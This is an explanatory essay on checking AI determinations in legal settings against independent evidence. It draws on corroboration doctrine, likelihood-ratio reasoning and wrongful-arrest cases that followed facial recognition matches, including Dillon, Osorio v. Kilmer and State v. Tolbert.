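# Checking AI determinations in legal settings against independent evidence

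## What it means to corroborate an AI determination

Police forces, courts, public agencies and lawyers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce statements about particular cases, for example that the man in a shop's video is a certain person, that someone fired a gun at a certain corner, or that a claimant hid income. An AI determination is an output that states a fact or conclusion about one case and that someone may act on with legal effect. Corroborating it means finding support for it in evidence that does not derive from the output itself.

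Suppose a camera in a pharmacy films a theft at 2:10 on a Tuesday afternoon. Software compares the thief's face with driver's license photographs and returns the name of a warehouse worker. A detective asks the man's employer for his time card, which shows that he clocked in at noon, forty miles away, and clocked out at eight. The card might be wrong, since a colleague could have punched it for him. But it is no more likely to be wrong when the face software is wrong, so it is independent evidence. Here it contradicts the match, which is just as useful to the detective as corroboration. The match was only a lead, meaning information that justifies further investigation but not yet an arrest, and it is probably wrong.

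She could have done other things that look like checking, such as asking how well the software performs. Validation means testing how often a system is right in general. Suppose trials found that 95 of every 100 names the software returned were correct, which would give it a positive predictive value of 95%. She could use that figure to judge how seriously to take a name before she knows anything else, but not to determine whether the warehouse worker is one of the 95 correct matches or the 5 wrong ones.

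Only the time card gives her a fact from outside the match. She could also ask why the software chose him, and the vendor might explain accurately that the score rested mostly on the eyes and the jaw, even if the software had chosen the wrong man. Or she could compare the two photographs herself, decide that they look alike and sign a form. Her approval would make a person answerable for the decision. But people tend to go along with a machine, and even if she didn't, a resemblance that misled the software may well mislead her too, because she is looking at the same two faces.

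### Before action and after it

A real-time check is completed before anyone acts on the output. It can take two weeks, provided nobody makes the arrest or imposes the penalty until it is done. An after-the-fact audit examines outputs that people have already acted on, either case by case or by sample.

If the detective reads the time card before she seeks a warrant, the warehouse worker is not arrested. If his lawyer finds it three weeks later, a court can drop the charge and the police can correct their files, but they cannot undo the nights he spent in jail. A benefits agency can repay money that it wrongly withheld, though perhaps not in time to stop an eviction. An audit can therefore only repair harm to the person concerned, but it can prevent harm to others if the agency changes its practice in response to the findings.

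Audits do have one advantage, which is that more evidence may exist by then. How much more depends on the kind of determination.

| AI determination | Evidence that could confirm it | Evidence that could refute it | When the evidence becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity match (a face search returns a suspect's name) | Stolen goods in the person's possession; phone or card records that place the person at the scene | A time card, travel record or hospital record from the same hour; a scar or tattoo that does not fit | Employer and custody records within hours or days; phone records after a legal demand; shop video only until the recorder overwrites it |
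| Event detection (sensors report a gunshot) | Shell casings, a wounded person, fresh bullet damage, a call from someone who heard the shot | Video or a witness showing fireworks or a backfiring engine | Mostly after officers reach the scene |
| Generated document (software drafts a police report) | The original recording; notes that the officer made before reading the draft | A recording in which the reported words or acts do not occur; dispatch times that conflict with the draft | Usually before the officer signs |
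| Legal citation (software supplies a case for a brief) | The opinion itself, in an official or established collection, with the quoted passage in it | A different case at that volume and page; an opinion that holds the opposite | At once, before filing |
| Eligibility or fraud finding (software flags a benefit claim) | Payroll or bank records showing income that the claimant did not report | Pay slips for the weeks in question; proof that the claimant did report the income | Days or weeks, often only after the agency asks the claimant or employer |

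A lawyer who cites an AI-invented case in a filing has little excuse, because a short search would have shown that the case doesn't exist. Gunshot alerts are harder to check. Officers have to act on an alert by going to the scene before they can learn whether it was right, and finding no casings there proves little, since a shooter may have picked them up or used a revolver. With identity matches, the evidence needed to check the match usually exists on the first day and the detective only has to ask for it, so the wrongful arrests that have followed face matches are especially hard to defend.

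### Accomplices, perjurers and informants

Courts required corroboration long before they had software to check, beginning with human sources they had reason to distrust, such as accomplices. Eugene Cerruti's *The Demise of the Aguilar-Spinelli Rule* (1984) describes the medieval practice of "approvement", under which a convicted criminal could accuse others, going free if they were found guilty and hanging if they were not. Some American states still refuse to convict on an accomplice's word alone. California's Penal Code requires other evidence that tends to connect the defendant with the crime, and evidence merely that the crime took place is not enough. Similarly, a shell casing may confirm that someone fired a gun without connecting any particular person to the shot.

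Perjury has a stricter rule. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weiler v. United States* (1945), the prosecution must produce two independent witnesses, or one witness and corroborating circumstances. This is a milder form of a requirement from the seventeenth-century English Court of Star Chamber. According to the federal appeals judges in *United States v. Weiler*, that court required two oaths against the defendant's one, with little regard to whether anyone was believable. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual page, *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes*, also says that a conviction under the main federal perjury statute may not rest on one unsupported witness.

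The quality of supporting evidence matters more than its quantity. In *Hammer v. United States* (1926), a man named Trinz had sworn to a bankruptcy referee that he had lent money to the bankrupt, and later swore at trial that this was untrue. The U.S. Supreme Court saw two conflicting oaths with nothing to support either, and contrasted the case with those in which the defendant's own transactions, documents or letters expose the lie. Under *Weiler*, as restated by a later appeals court and reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, supporting evidence must be trustworthy and must, if true, back up the witness's account. The judges in *United States v. Hiss* added that it should supply independent proof of facts inconsistent with innocence. Even a trustworthy time card would not help if it placed the warehouse worker at his post on Monday, since the theft was on Tuesday.

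Informants are the closest analogy to software, because police act on their statements before any court has heard them. Two Supreme Court decisions of the 1960s, *Aguilar* and *Spinelli*, set a two-part test for warrants based on a tip. Cerruti explains that the police had to show how the informant knew what he claimed to know (his "basis of knowledge") and why anyone should believe him (his "veracity"). Lower courts did not always give much weight to veracity. In *United States v. Irby*, which Cerruti cites and which predates the test, police arrested a man at an airport after partly confirming a tip. The informant turned out to be an addict who had been diagnosed as a pathological liar, but the appeals court considered this unimportant.

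### The anonymous letter in *Illinois v. Gates*

On May 3, 1978, the police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, received an unsigned letter about a couple named Sue and Lance Gates. The writer claimed that they made their living selling drugs. According to the letter, Sue would drive their car to Florida that day and fly home, and Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back with more than $100,000 worth of drugs in the trunk. The writer added that they had a similar quantity in their basement.

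Detective Mader found an airline reservation for an "L. Gates". Federal agents watched Lance land in West Palm Beach and go to a motel room in Susan Gates's name. At seven the next morning, they saw him drive north with a woman. On these facts, a judge issued a warrant to search the house and the car. The police waited for the couple to arrive and found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. Three levels of Illinois courts held that the warrant lacked probable cause, the legal ground that a search requires.

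The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in 1983. The majority was inclined to agree that the letter alone was not enough, since it gave no reason to think the writer was honest and no indication of how the writer knew. But it abandoned the two-part test. A judge should consider all the circumstances together and decide whether there is "a fair probability" that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place, and strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. Here Mader's work made up for not knowing who the writer was. The majority reasoned that someone who is right about some things is more likely to be right about others, and that the writer probably learned of travel plans like these from the Gateses or from someone they trusted.

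A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge thinks there is a 10% chance the writer has inside knowledge, and that an insider would forecast the trip correctly 90% of the time and an outsider 5% of the time. A correct forecast then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 18 gives odds of 18 to 9, which raises the chance of inside knowledge from 10% to about 67%.

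That is a large jump, but it is in the probability that the writer had inside knowledge of a *trip*. A spiteful neighbor who had heard about the trip could have predicted it equally well whether or not the couple sold drugs, so if the writer was such a neighbor, the ratio for the accusation itself is 1. The majority conceded that the source might have been a talkative neighbor or a travel agent, but answered that probable cause does not require certainty.

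The Illinois court had objected that the police confirmed only innocent acts. The majority replied that innocent acts can be suspicious, and that what matters is how suspicious they are. Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought these acts were hardly suspicious. He also noticed that the writer had wrongly said Sue would fly home, when she drove back with her husband. In the writer's version, one spouse was always in Bloomingdale, perhaps guarding the basement, but in fact both were over a thousand miles away. The majority correctly answered that informants need not be infallible, but Stevens's argument about the house is stronger, because a confirmed drive from Florida is evidence of what might be in the car and much weaker evidence of what might be in the basement.

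Stevens also pointed out that the marijuana in the trunk could not justify the warrant, because the judge did not know about it when he signed it. Likewise, finding in an audit that an AI output was correct does not show that anyone had good grounds to act on it at the time.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend the doctrine further. An unknown caller had accurately described a person and said he was carrying a gun. The Court held that the tip did not justify stopping him, because the caller had predicted nothing the police could test, and a tip must be reliable about the illegality as well as the person's identity. Similarly, officers who confirm that a face match has the right address and date of birth have only identified somebody, as the police did in *J.L.*

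### Software as an informant

Michael Rich's *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) compares informants with programs that search government data for people likely to be engaged in crime. The comparison has some merit. The *Gates* majority said that a tip from an informant with an unusually reliable record of predicting certain crimes in a locality should not be rejected merely because he leaves out how he knows. Few human informants have a record that anyone could audit. In *Draper v. United States* (1959), which the majority treated as the classic case on corroboration, the record was an officer's statement that he had always found the informant accurate.

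An agency can judge the reliability of software better than that of an informant, provided that it learns how the flagged cases turned out. Erica Goldberg, in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, argues that courts can and should quantify the reliability of drug-sniffing dogs, facial recognition and DNA matching. Ric Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, is more optimistic. He expects predictive algorithms to make findings of suspicion far more accurate, so that police stop fewer innocent people, once courts can be sure that the programs do not rely on improper factors such as race. Software also lacks an informant's incentive to give information in exchange for a shorter prison sentence, though its vendor may have an interest in keeping a contract.

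This validation leaves open whether the program is right in a particular case. Police can question a human source further about what he saw and may expose errors or lies in his account. A citizen who invents a crime also risks prosecution, which was one reason the *Gates* majority gave for trusting an honest citizen's report more readily. An investigator can and should request the data behind a program's score, because the Court has long refused to let judges ratify "the bare conclusions of others". But the program did not witness the event, so more output from it adds no recollection of what happened.

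The comparison is weakest for innocent details. In *Gates*, these details counted because one person seemed to know about both the trip and the drugs, so being right about the trip was some evidence of inside knowledge about the drugs. Software has no such knowledge. The programs Rich describes take innocent details as input and infer the accusation from them, using correlations between innocent conduct and crime.

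Suppose a program flags a benefit claim as fraudulent and lists the claimant's address, her employer and two bank deposits. An investigator checks all four details and finds them correct. If such details are correct in 97% of genuine frauds and in 97% of false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the investigator knows no more than before about whether the claimant committed fraud. A wrong detail would have been informative, because an accusation based on somebody else's deposits fails. To learn more, the investigator has to test the program's inference by finding out whether the deposits were wages or a loan repayment from the claimant's brother.

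Predictions are a partial exception. Suppose a program used other data to forecast a payment that no database yet contained, and the payment then arrived. This would resemble the confirmed trip in *Gates*. It would be evidence that the program forecasts payments well, but the investigator would still need to find out what the payment was for.

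## Choosing evidence that is independent of the AI output

An investigator who knows which data went into a fraud score can see that the same data cannot confirm it. Police using facial recognition have a harder time recognizing evidence that isn't independent, because an honest witness who has never heard of the software may repeat its error.

### From a picture to a candidate list

A face search begins with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, usually from a surveillance camera. The software locates the face, may resize or sharpen it, and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this template with those of known people, gives each a similarity score, and returns the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list.

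Most or all of the people on a list of face recognition matches are innocent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) points out that a list of several people contains at most one culprit. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, yet the software can still return the faces most like his. ACLU lawyers filed the complaint for Robert Dillon, whom police arrested on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home.

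Dillon's similarity score of 93% measures how close two templates are, not the chance that he was the man in the video. It doesn't account for how many other people would have scored as high, and in a large database there may be many. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system that returned Dillon, held more than 38.5 million mugshots and driver's license photographs in 2022. If, for illustration, the software gave a high score to only one innocent face in a million, a search of that database would return 38 or 39 innocent faces. If the list also included one photograph of the culprit, a candidate picked from it at random would have about a 1 in 40 chance of being the right man.

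The top candidate may do much better than that if the probe image is sharp, but the image in Dillon's case was poor. According to the lawsuit, as described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), an officer watching the restaurant's video photographed the screen with his cell phone. The face in the pictures was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

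### Why a lineup may only repeat the match

Police often test a candidate by placing his photograph in a lineup with photographs of several fillers, people they know to be innocent, and asking a witness to pick out the culprit. If they had found him through a tip and he was innocent, he would resemble the culprit only by coincidence, so if the witness picked him, that would be strong evidence against him.

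After a face search, the candidate is in the lineup because he resembles the culprit. Police also tend to choose fillers who look like the candidate, and these fillers will usually look less like the culprit than he does. He is therefore likely to be the closest match in the lineup even if he is innocent. The ACLU of Florida concludes that a witness who picks him "merely repeats" the software's error.

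A lineup pick is much weaker evidence when a search chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that the candidate has a 50% chance of being the culprit and that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup. If they pick an unrelated innocent suspect 5% of the time, a pick has a likelihood ratio of 12 (0.60 / 0.05) and raises the probability of guilt from 50% to about 92%. If a search chose the innocent suspect for his resemblance and witnesses pick him 40% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises to 60%. A 50% starting probability is also generous. For the candidate with a 1 in 40 chance, the same pick would raise the probability to about 4%.

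An officer who thinks he has reached 92% has used the wrong denominator. The ratio he needs is:

*probability of a pick if the candidate is the culprit ÷ probability of a pick if he is innocent and the search returned him*

Dropping the last five words changes 40% to 5%. Those words make no difference for the warehouse worker's time card, because his face cannot affect it. Statisticians call this conditional independence, which means that once we fix whether the candidate is the culprit, the match no longer helps to predict the other evidence. The condition is important because correct matches and correct time cards will usually agree, since both depend on who the thief was, and so agreement cannot be a test of independence. An investigator has to ask what the evidence would look like if the candidate were an innocent lookalike.

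A lineup can still help to clear a lookalike. On the figures above, witnesses fail to pick the culprit 40% of the time and the lookalike 60% of the time, so a failure to pick the suspect has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 and lowers the probability that the suspect is the culprit from 50% to 40%.

The 40% is an assumption, and the ACLU's argument rests on how police build lineups rather than on experiments with witnesses. Its lawyers report that in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests after false face matches in the United States, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. These cases show that the error happens but not how often, because police may never make an arrest when a witness rejects a false match. To measure the rate, researchers could stage a theft in front of volunteers. Some volunteers would then see a lineup containing an innocent man whom a face search had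 returned for the thief's picture, and others would see one containing an innocent man who merely fit a verbal description of the thief. The rates at which the two groups picked the innocent man could replace the 40% and the 5%.

Police could also reduce the candidate's advantage by using fillers who resemble the probe image as closely as he does, such as other people from the candidate list who were in custody at the time of the crime. That would make the lineup harder for witnesses when the candidate is the culprit, so this method needs testing too.

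A lineup identification adds no evidence if the witness is guessing. With six people in a lineup, a guessing witness has a one in six chance of picking the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. In St. Louis, police built a case on a face search for one of the men who had attacked a security guard and left him with a brain injury. The man in the probe image wore a hood and a medical mask. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* recounts how the guard, who had repeatedly said that he could not remember his attackers, first leaned toward another man in a six-person lineup. He wavered, then picked the suspect, Christopher Gatlin, after an officer encouraged him to consider complexion and clothing. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail before a judge threw out the identification.

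### Other evidence that fails the test

A criminal record can fail in the same way. The St. Louis system searched more than 250,000 mugshots, so everyone it returned had an arrest record, guilty or not. The mere existence of a record is therefore uninformative, though a previous conviction for the same unusual crime might help. In 2015, face recognition software in Jacksonville gave a low score to a match with Willie Lynch. According to the ACLU of Florida, an analyst sent officers his photograph and criminal history and told them that he was probably the man who had sold fifty dollars' worth of crack cocaine.

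Location data can be just as misleading. *Suspecting with Data* (Fan, 2025) describes the arrest of Jorge Molina. Police had asked which phones were near a murder and learned that one was logged in to Molina's accounts. They arrested him despite evidence that his stepfather used Molina's phone and car. If they had then found the car in footage from a nearby camera, the footage would have looked like a second piece of evidence against Molina, but the stepfather could have been carrying the phone and driving the car.

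Features outside the face are more useful, because a man whose face resembles the culprit's is no more likely than other men to share his tattoos or lack of them. Kylese Perryman sued after police arrested him over a carjacking and robbery near Minneapolis. CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology* reports that video from a Walmart where the culprits used stolen cards showed a suspect without tattoos, but Perryman has them. Another video showed him at a party at the time of the crime. Bloomington settled and agreed to change how it alerts other agencies about suspects.

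Perryman's lawyers also complained that investigators had not held a lineup, while Dillon's complain that they did. Both can be right, because a lineup is useful if it clears a lookalike, even though it adds little if it implicates him.

### What the police had, and who looked at it

The attempted luring in Dillon's case took place shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Reason's account of the lawsuit, the man was picking up food ordered in advance, so McDonald's probably had an account name and a payment record. Dillon's lawyers allege that the police never asked for them. The manager recognized the man as a regular customer, and his earlier visits might have left clearer video or more card payments. Any such evidence would have existed before the face search, and Dillon's resemblance to the culprit could not have affected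 it.

The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, did make one independent check by searching a database of license plate readers, cameras that record passing cars. He found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the area within 48 hours of the crime. Police also telephoned Dillon, who denied involvement. He told the officer that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026). A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup, though his lawyers allege that the employee had not seen the crime. They also allege that O'Connell used the match and the lineup identification to obtain an arrest warrant but left out the plate-reader result, the denial and the poor quality of the probe image.

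The plate-reader result proves little by itself, because Dillon could have come in somebody else's car. Suppose the cameras had a 30% chance of catching his car if he made the trip and almost no chance if he stayed at home. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, which lowers the 60% from the lineup example to about 51%.

The manager's remark weakens the case against him much more. Suppose a restaurant manager would call the culprit a regular 40% of the time if the culprit was local, but only 2% of the time if he lived 300 miles away. The ratio is 0.05, which lowers the probability from 51% to about 5%. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the two facts as unrelated. But anyone could have weighed the remark with a map, without a warrant or a database. The scar is harder to judge, because a blurred picture might not have shown one.

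Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months after the arrest, when Dillon's lawyer gave them evidence that Dillon had been at work on the day of the alleged crime. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search for the Jacksonville Beach police, has declined to comment because of the lawsuit. The Pinellas County office did not respond to Wired's request for comment, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) no longer lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

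Angela Lipps spent about six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, though she lived some 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never visited the state. In her lawsuit against the city of Fargo and a detective, Lucas Heck, she alleges that he sought a warrant based only on a facial recognition match. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that, according to the complaint, no transaction placed her in North Dakota, no bank employee identified her, and she did not look like the woman in the video.

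Two police forces were involved in that search. The neighboring West Fargo department held the license for Clearview AI's software and says it has received "numerous requests" from the Fargo force to use it. Lipps's lawyers say West Fargo's own policy forbids officers from relying solely on a face match. When one force runs a search for another, the person who writes the warrant application may never see the first force's rules for using the software.

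The ACLU of Florida also alleges that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested Jalil Richardson, from Charlotte, North Carolina, for a car theft after a false match and a photo lineup, with no meaningful independent corroboration. He spent nearly three months in jail before the state attorney dropped all charges in May 2026.

Dillon, Lipps and Richardson all lived far from the crime. A search of a large database can return a lookalike from anywhere the database covers, but most people who steal a car or eat regularly at a certain restaurant live nearby, so a distant address should lower the starting odds that the match is correct. People who lived far away may be overrepresented among the known cases, though, because someone who was three states away can prove it more easily than someone who was home alone two streets from the scene. Innocent people who lived nearby may therefore still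 be in prison.

In *Arrested by AI*, Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer (2025) of the *Washington Post* reviewed 23 police departments that had detailed records of their face searches. They found that 15 had arrested people named by the software without having any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. We can't tell from the review how many of those people were innocent, but it suggests that skipping the checks that were missing in the lawsuits is common practice, at least among departments with records good enough to examine.

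### Rules that call a match a lead

Most of these departments already had a rule against what they did. A Jacksonville Beach police order that took effect in 2022 describes search results as "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination". Dillon's lawyers object that the order gives no guidance on what evidence an officer must obtain before seeking a warrant or holding a lineup. An officer who decides that two similar photographs show the same man could say that he has made his own determination.

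In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match and a lineup, and held him for about thirty hours. The 2024 settlement of his lawsuit bars them from arresting someone based only on a match, or only on a match followed by a lineup. They also may not hold the lineup until they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. Indiana also forbids arrests based only on a match and a photo lineup, according to the ACLU of Florida.

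Article 26(10) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers searches of recorded images. Once it applies, police looking for a particular suspect will need authorization from a judge or a similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They will not need authorization for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offense. This exception could cover searches like the one that returned Dillon, since the police had video of a crime and wanted a name. Even when this exception applies, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output.

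Fan would require corroboration before police could arrest someone, or a court could convict them, based on a face match or other large data search. She argues that evidence law suits this problem better than the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, because courts have read the amendment mainly as protecting privacy rather than accuracy.

| Rule | What must support an arrest | Would a match and a lineup pick be enough? |
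|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville Beach police order | The agency's own determination of identity | Apparently |
| Detroit settlement | Evidence beyond a match and a lineup that follows it | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(10) | Something besides the system's output | Probably, on the wording alone |
| Fan's proposal | Corroboration | Only if courts count the pick as corroboration |

Many such rules are weak because of the word "solely". An officer with a match and a witness is not relying solely on the match, even if the witness picked the suspect for the same reason the software returned him. Fan's term, "corroboration", has the same weakness unless a court asks where the evidence came from. One of her examples shows why a court should ask. Harvey Murphy was in California when two men robbed a Sunglass Hut store in Houston. He alleges that the company's loss-prevention staff, who had obtained a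 false match, prepared the store manager before the police showed the manager Murphy's picture. The manager then identified him.

A fixed requirement is open to objections. *Gates* abandoned one for informants, and a very good match from a sharp photograph surely deserves some weight. Police may sometimes have nothing else to go on, but Fan's rule would still let them investigate the person, and most adults have phone, payment and work records. The delay matters when the suspect is dangerous. It may justify watching him while an officer telephones his employer, but a lineup would still not be independent of the match.

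### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered a case with almost no evidence besides the match. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the legal news site Diario Judicial, describes the case in detail. On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driver's license that the teller thought was fake. He left without the money, but the cameras had filmed his whole face.

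Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the video through face recognition software. It returned a booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a picture from a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that both showed Osorio, but his reasons are not in the record. In a sworn complaint, he wrote that he had found the booking photograph using investigative tools, compared it with the video and found that the men matched. He did not mention the software. In the case file's images, Osorio and the man at the bank are both Black men with facial hair, but they otherwise look little alike.

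By that account, officers arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until January 24. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the check. Under the policy the Florence department already had, a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, asked for judgment on the pleadings, a decision on the written claims before either side produces evidence. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused, writing that the Fourth Amendment does not allow an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted from Reuters in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Apart from the match, Kilmer's complaint described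 the crime but included nothing that connected Osorio with the bank.

Kilmer relied on an appeals court decision, *Snyder v. United States*, which held that merely failing to verify information does not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith said the decision did not help Kilmer because nobody in *Snyder* had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and because the information there had come from an FBI file. In Meredith's view, failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from failing to check what AI has produced.

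The distinction between FBI files and face searches is sound if it concerns how the information was obtained. An entry in an FBI file normally records something that an identifiable person found out about a known individual, while a face search may return a lookalike even when the culprit is not in the database. Which agency's file the information appears in should not matter. If an FBI file contains a name that an analyst got from a face search, an officer who relies on that name is relying on unverified AI output.

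Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. He thought the violation was obvious even without a closely similar precedent. He imagined a detective who walks down a street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passerby robbed a bank. The comparison understates the software's value as evidence, as he partly conceded, because the toy's answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and a good face match has a much higher one. But he objected to trusting either without question.

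The ruling is narrower than the Magic 8 Ball remark suggests. At this stage the judge had to treat Osorio's allegations as true, and he said that Kilmer might still obtain immunity if the evidence showed otherwise. The case also involves both an unchecked match and an alleged failure to tell the court about it, so it does not settle what would happen to an officer who honestly disclosed an unchecked match. Still, Meredith used the Fourth Amendment to protect accuracy, which Fan thought it was poorly suited to do, though the ruling came too late to prevent Osorio's arrest.

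### *State v. Tolbert*

Police in Cleveland had far more evidence than a facial recognition match. On February 14, 2024, street cameras recorded a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit shooting another man twice in the back. The shooter had appeared near 403 East 152nd Street before the shooting and ran back toward it afterward. Detectives watched the area on live cameras, and on February 20 they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk go to a nearby store. They sent pictures from the store's video to a regional intelligence office, the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which used Clearview's software and returned the name of Qeyeon Tolbert. Police said Tolbert was on parole at 403 East 152nd Street, Apartment 1.

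Detective Michael Legg wrote in his application for a search warrant that police had "received an identification" from the Fusion Center. He did not mention face recognition or include the center's disclaimer, which told investigators to treat results as leads and to "independently verify identifications". Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment. The trial judge suppressed this evidence, comparing the face recognition result to an anonymous informant whose information was "admittedly unreliable".

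An Ohio appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 because the trial judge had not made the findings the law requires. Judge Deena Calabrese wrote for a unanimous panel in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025). She explained that the trial judge had not decided whether Legg made false statements deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, or whether the application would still establish probable cause without any such statements. The trial judge had also made no finding on Tolbert's claim that Legg had turned a "likely match" into a positive identification. Under an earlier Ohio decision, *Castagnola*, that claim depended on how relevant and how complex the undisclosed inference was. The court sent the case back for those findings and did not hold that the match was good enough.

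By April 2026, prosecutors had appealed again, and the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) defended suppression. The brief quotes testimony that the search had supplied "multiple photos of multiple people" and argues that the rest of the application could not establish probable cause.

The parole address, if correct, is good independent evidence that the name is right. The man had walked to the store from the area of number 403, and a random lookalike from a collection of photographs scraped from the internet would almost certainly live somewhere else. The address is much weaker evidence that the man in the store was the killer. The detectives had found him by watching that address, so any resident they followed to the store would probably have had a matching address. To connect him to the killing, they relied on the killer's movements and on their comparison of clothes, build and walk.

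The police wanted to search an apartment, so they may have had little need for a name. They could have told the judge that the killer ran toward the building and that a man who looked like him had since gone in and out of the apartment's front entrance, which seems a reasonable case for a search. Tolbert's lawyers answered that the cameras never showed the killer entering number 403 that night but did show him entering and leaving number 363, and that a state database did not list the apartment as Tolbert's parole address. The police should have told the judge who signed the warrant about number 363, whatever the software had returned.

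Without the match, nothing in Kilmer's complaint connected Osorio with the check, but a good deal of other evidence still connected the apartment in Cleveland with the shooting. People could disagree about whether that evidence was enough, and the question would have been easier to decide if Legg had described the search accurately.

### Preparing a warrant application

Before she runs the face search, the detective in the pharmacy theft should list the evidence that already exists. It might include the till records, a car in the parking lot and a witness's description of the thief's height, voice or tattoos. She should get the description in writing before the search, so that nobody can shape it to fit a candidate. If the thief paid for anything or is known to the staff, the detective may not need the search.

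When the software returns a name, the detective should first look for evidence that would rule that person out, such as a time card showing he was at work. She should do this before any lineup, because a witness who picks a lookalike may then remember his face as the thief's, and she will be less inclined to keep investigating. A detective working on a past crime usually has time for these checks, but officers responding to a live face match may not.

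Suppose the time card clears the warehouse worker and the investigator moves on to the other 39 people on the list. If 5% of innocent people happened to be near the pharmacy that afternoon, she should expect to find about two such people by chance. Either would look suspicious if considered alone. The more candidates she examines, the weaker such a coincidence is as evidence, so she should record how many she examined and what she found about each.

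She can then cross out the match in her draft application, along with everything that depends on it, such as the lineup and her own comparison of the photographs. This is stricter than the law requires, because a judge may give some weight to a match that the police describe truthfully. But if nothing left in the draft connects the suspect with the theft, she is in Kilmer's position and should keep investigating.

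Finally, she should tell the judge how the name arose, including the evidence against it. If the best remaining candidate is a roofer, she might write:

> I searched driver's license photographs for faces similar to the one in the pharmacy's video. The software returned 40 people. Its results are leads and do not establish identity. I examined 12 of them and used work and travel records to exclude 11. The twelfth is Mr. R. His bank card was used to pay for parking outside the pharmacy at 2:04 p.m., six minutes before the theft. Before the search, a pharmacy clerk told me that the thief had a tattoo on his left hand. I do not know whether Mr. R. has one. No witness has seen his photograph.

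A judge who reads this can decide how much weight to give the parking payment after 12 inquiries, and may well tell her to find out about the tattoo first.

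## Making the output specific enough to check

The parking payment in that application is useful partly because someone could prove it false. It involves a particular card, place and minute, and both the bank and the parking operator should have a record of it. Suppose the detective had instead used a program that reported, "Mr. R.'s activity is consistent with involvement in retail theft." No record could contradict this, because both parking near the pharmacy and never going near it are consistent with involvement. Whatever she found would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

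Nobody can corroborate an AI determination unless it contains claims that an outside record could confirm or refute. Before buying a system, an agency can take a few sample outputs and ask which record would show each one to be wrong, and who holds that record. If nobody can answer, officers might still use the output to decide where to look, but they will never find out whether it was right.

### Splitting an answer into claims

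Suppose the program reports, with 97% confidence, that Mr. R. was at the pharmacy during the theft. That sentence contains at least three claims, which can be wrong in different ways.

| Claim | Source | Time and place | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone signed in to the pharmacy's guest Wi-Fi with a certain number | The Wi-Fi log, which the pharmacy holds | Tuesday, 2:03 to 2:14 p.m., in the shop or just outside | The log's clock may be a few minutes off |
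| The number belongs to Mr. R. | The phone company's account records | On that Tuesday | One person may pay for a whole family's phones |
| Mr. R. was carrying the phone | None; the program inferred it | The same eleven minutes | Someone may have borrowed the phone |

It is unclear what the 97% refers to. Suppose the first of the sentence's three claims has a 98% chance of being true, the second 95% if the first is true, and the third 80% if both are. The chance that all three are true is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 74%. A program that prints 97% beside the whole sentence may be reporting its confidence in only one of the claims.

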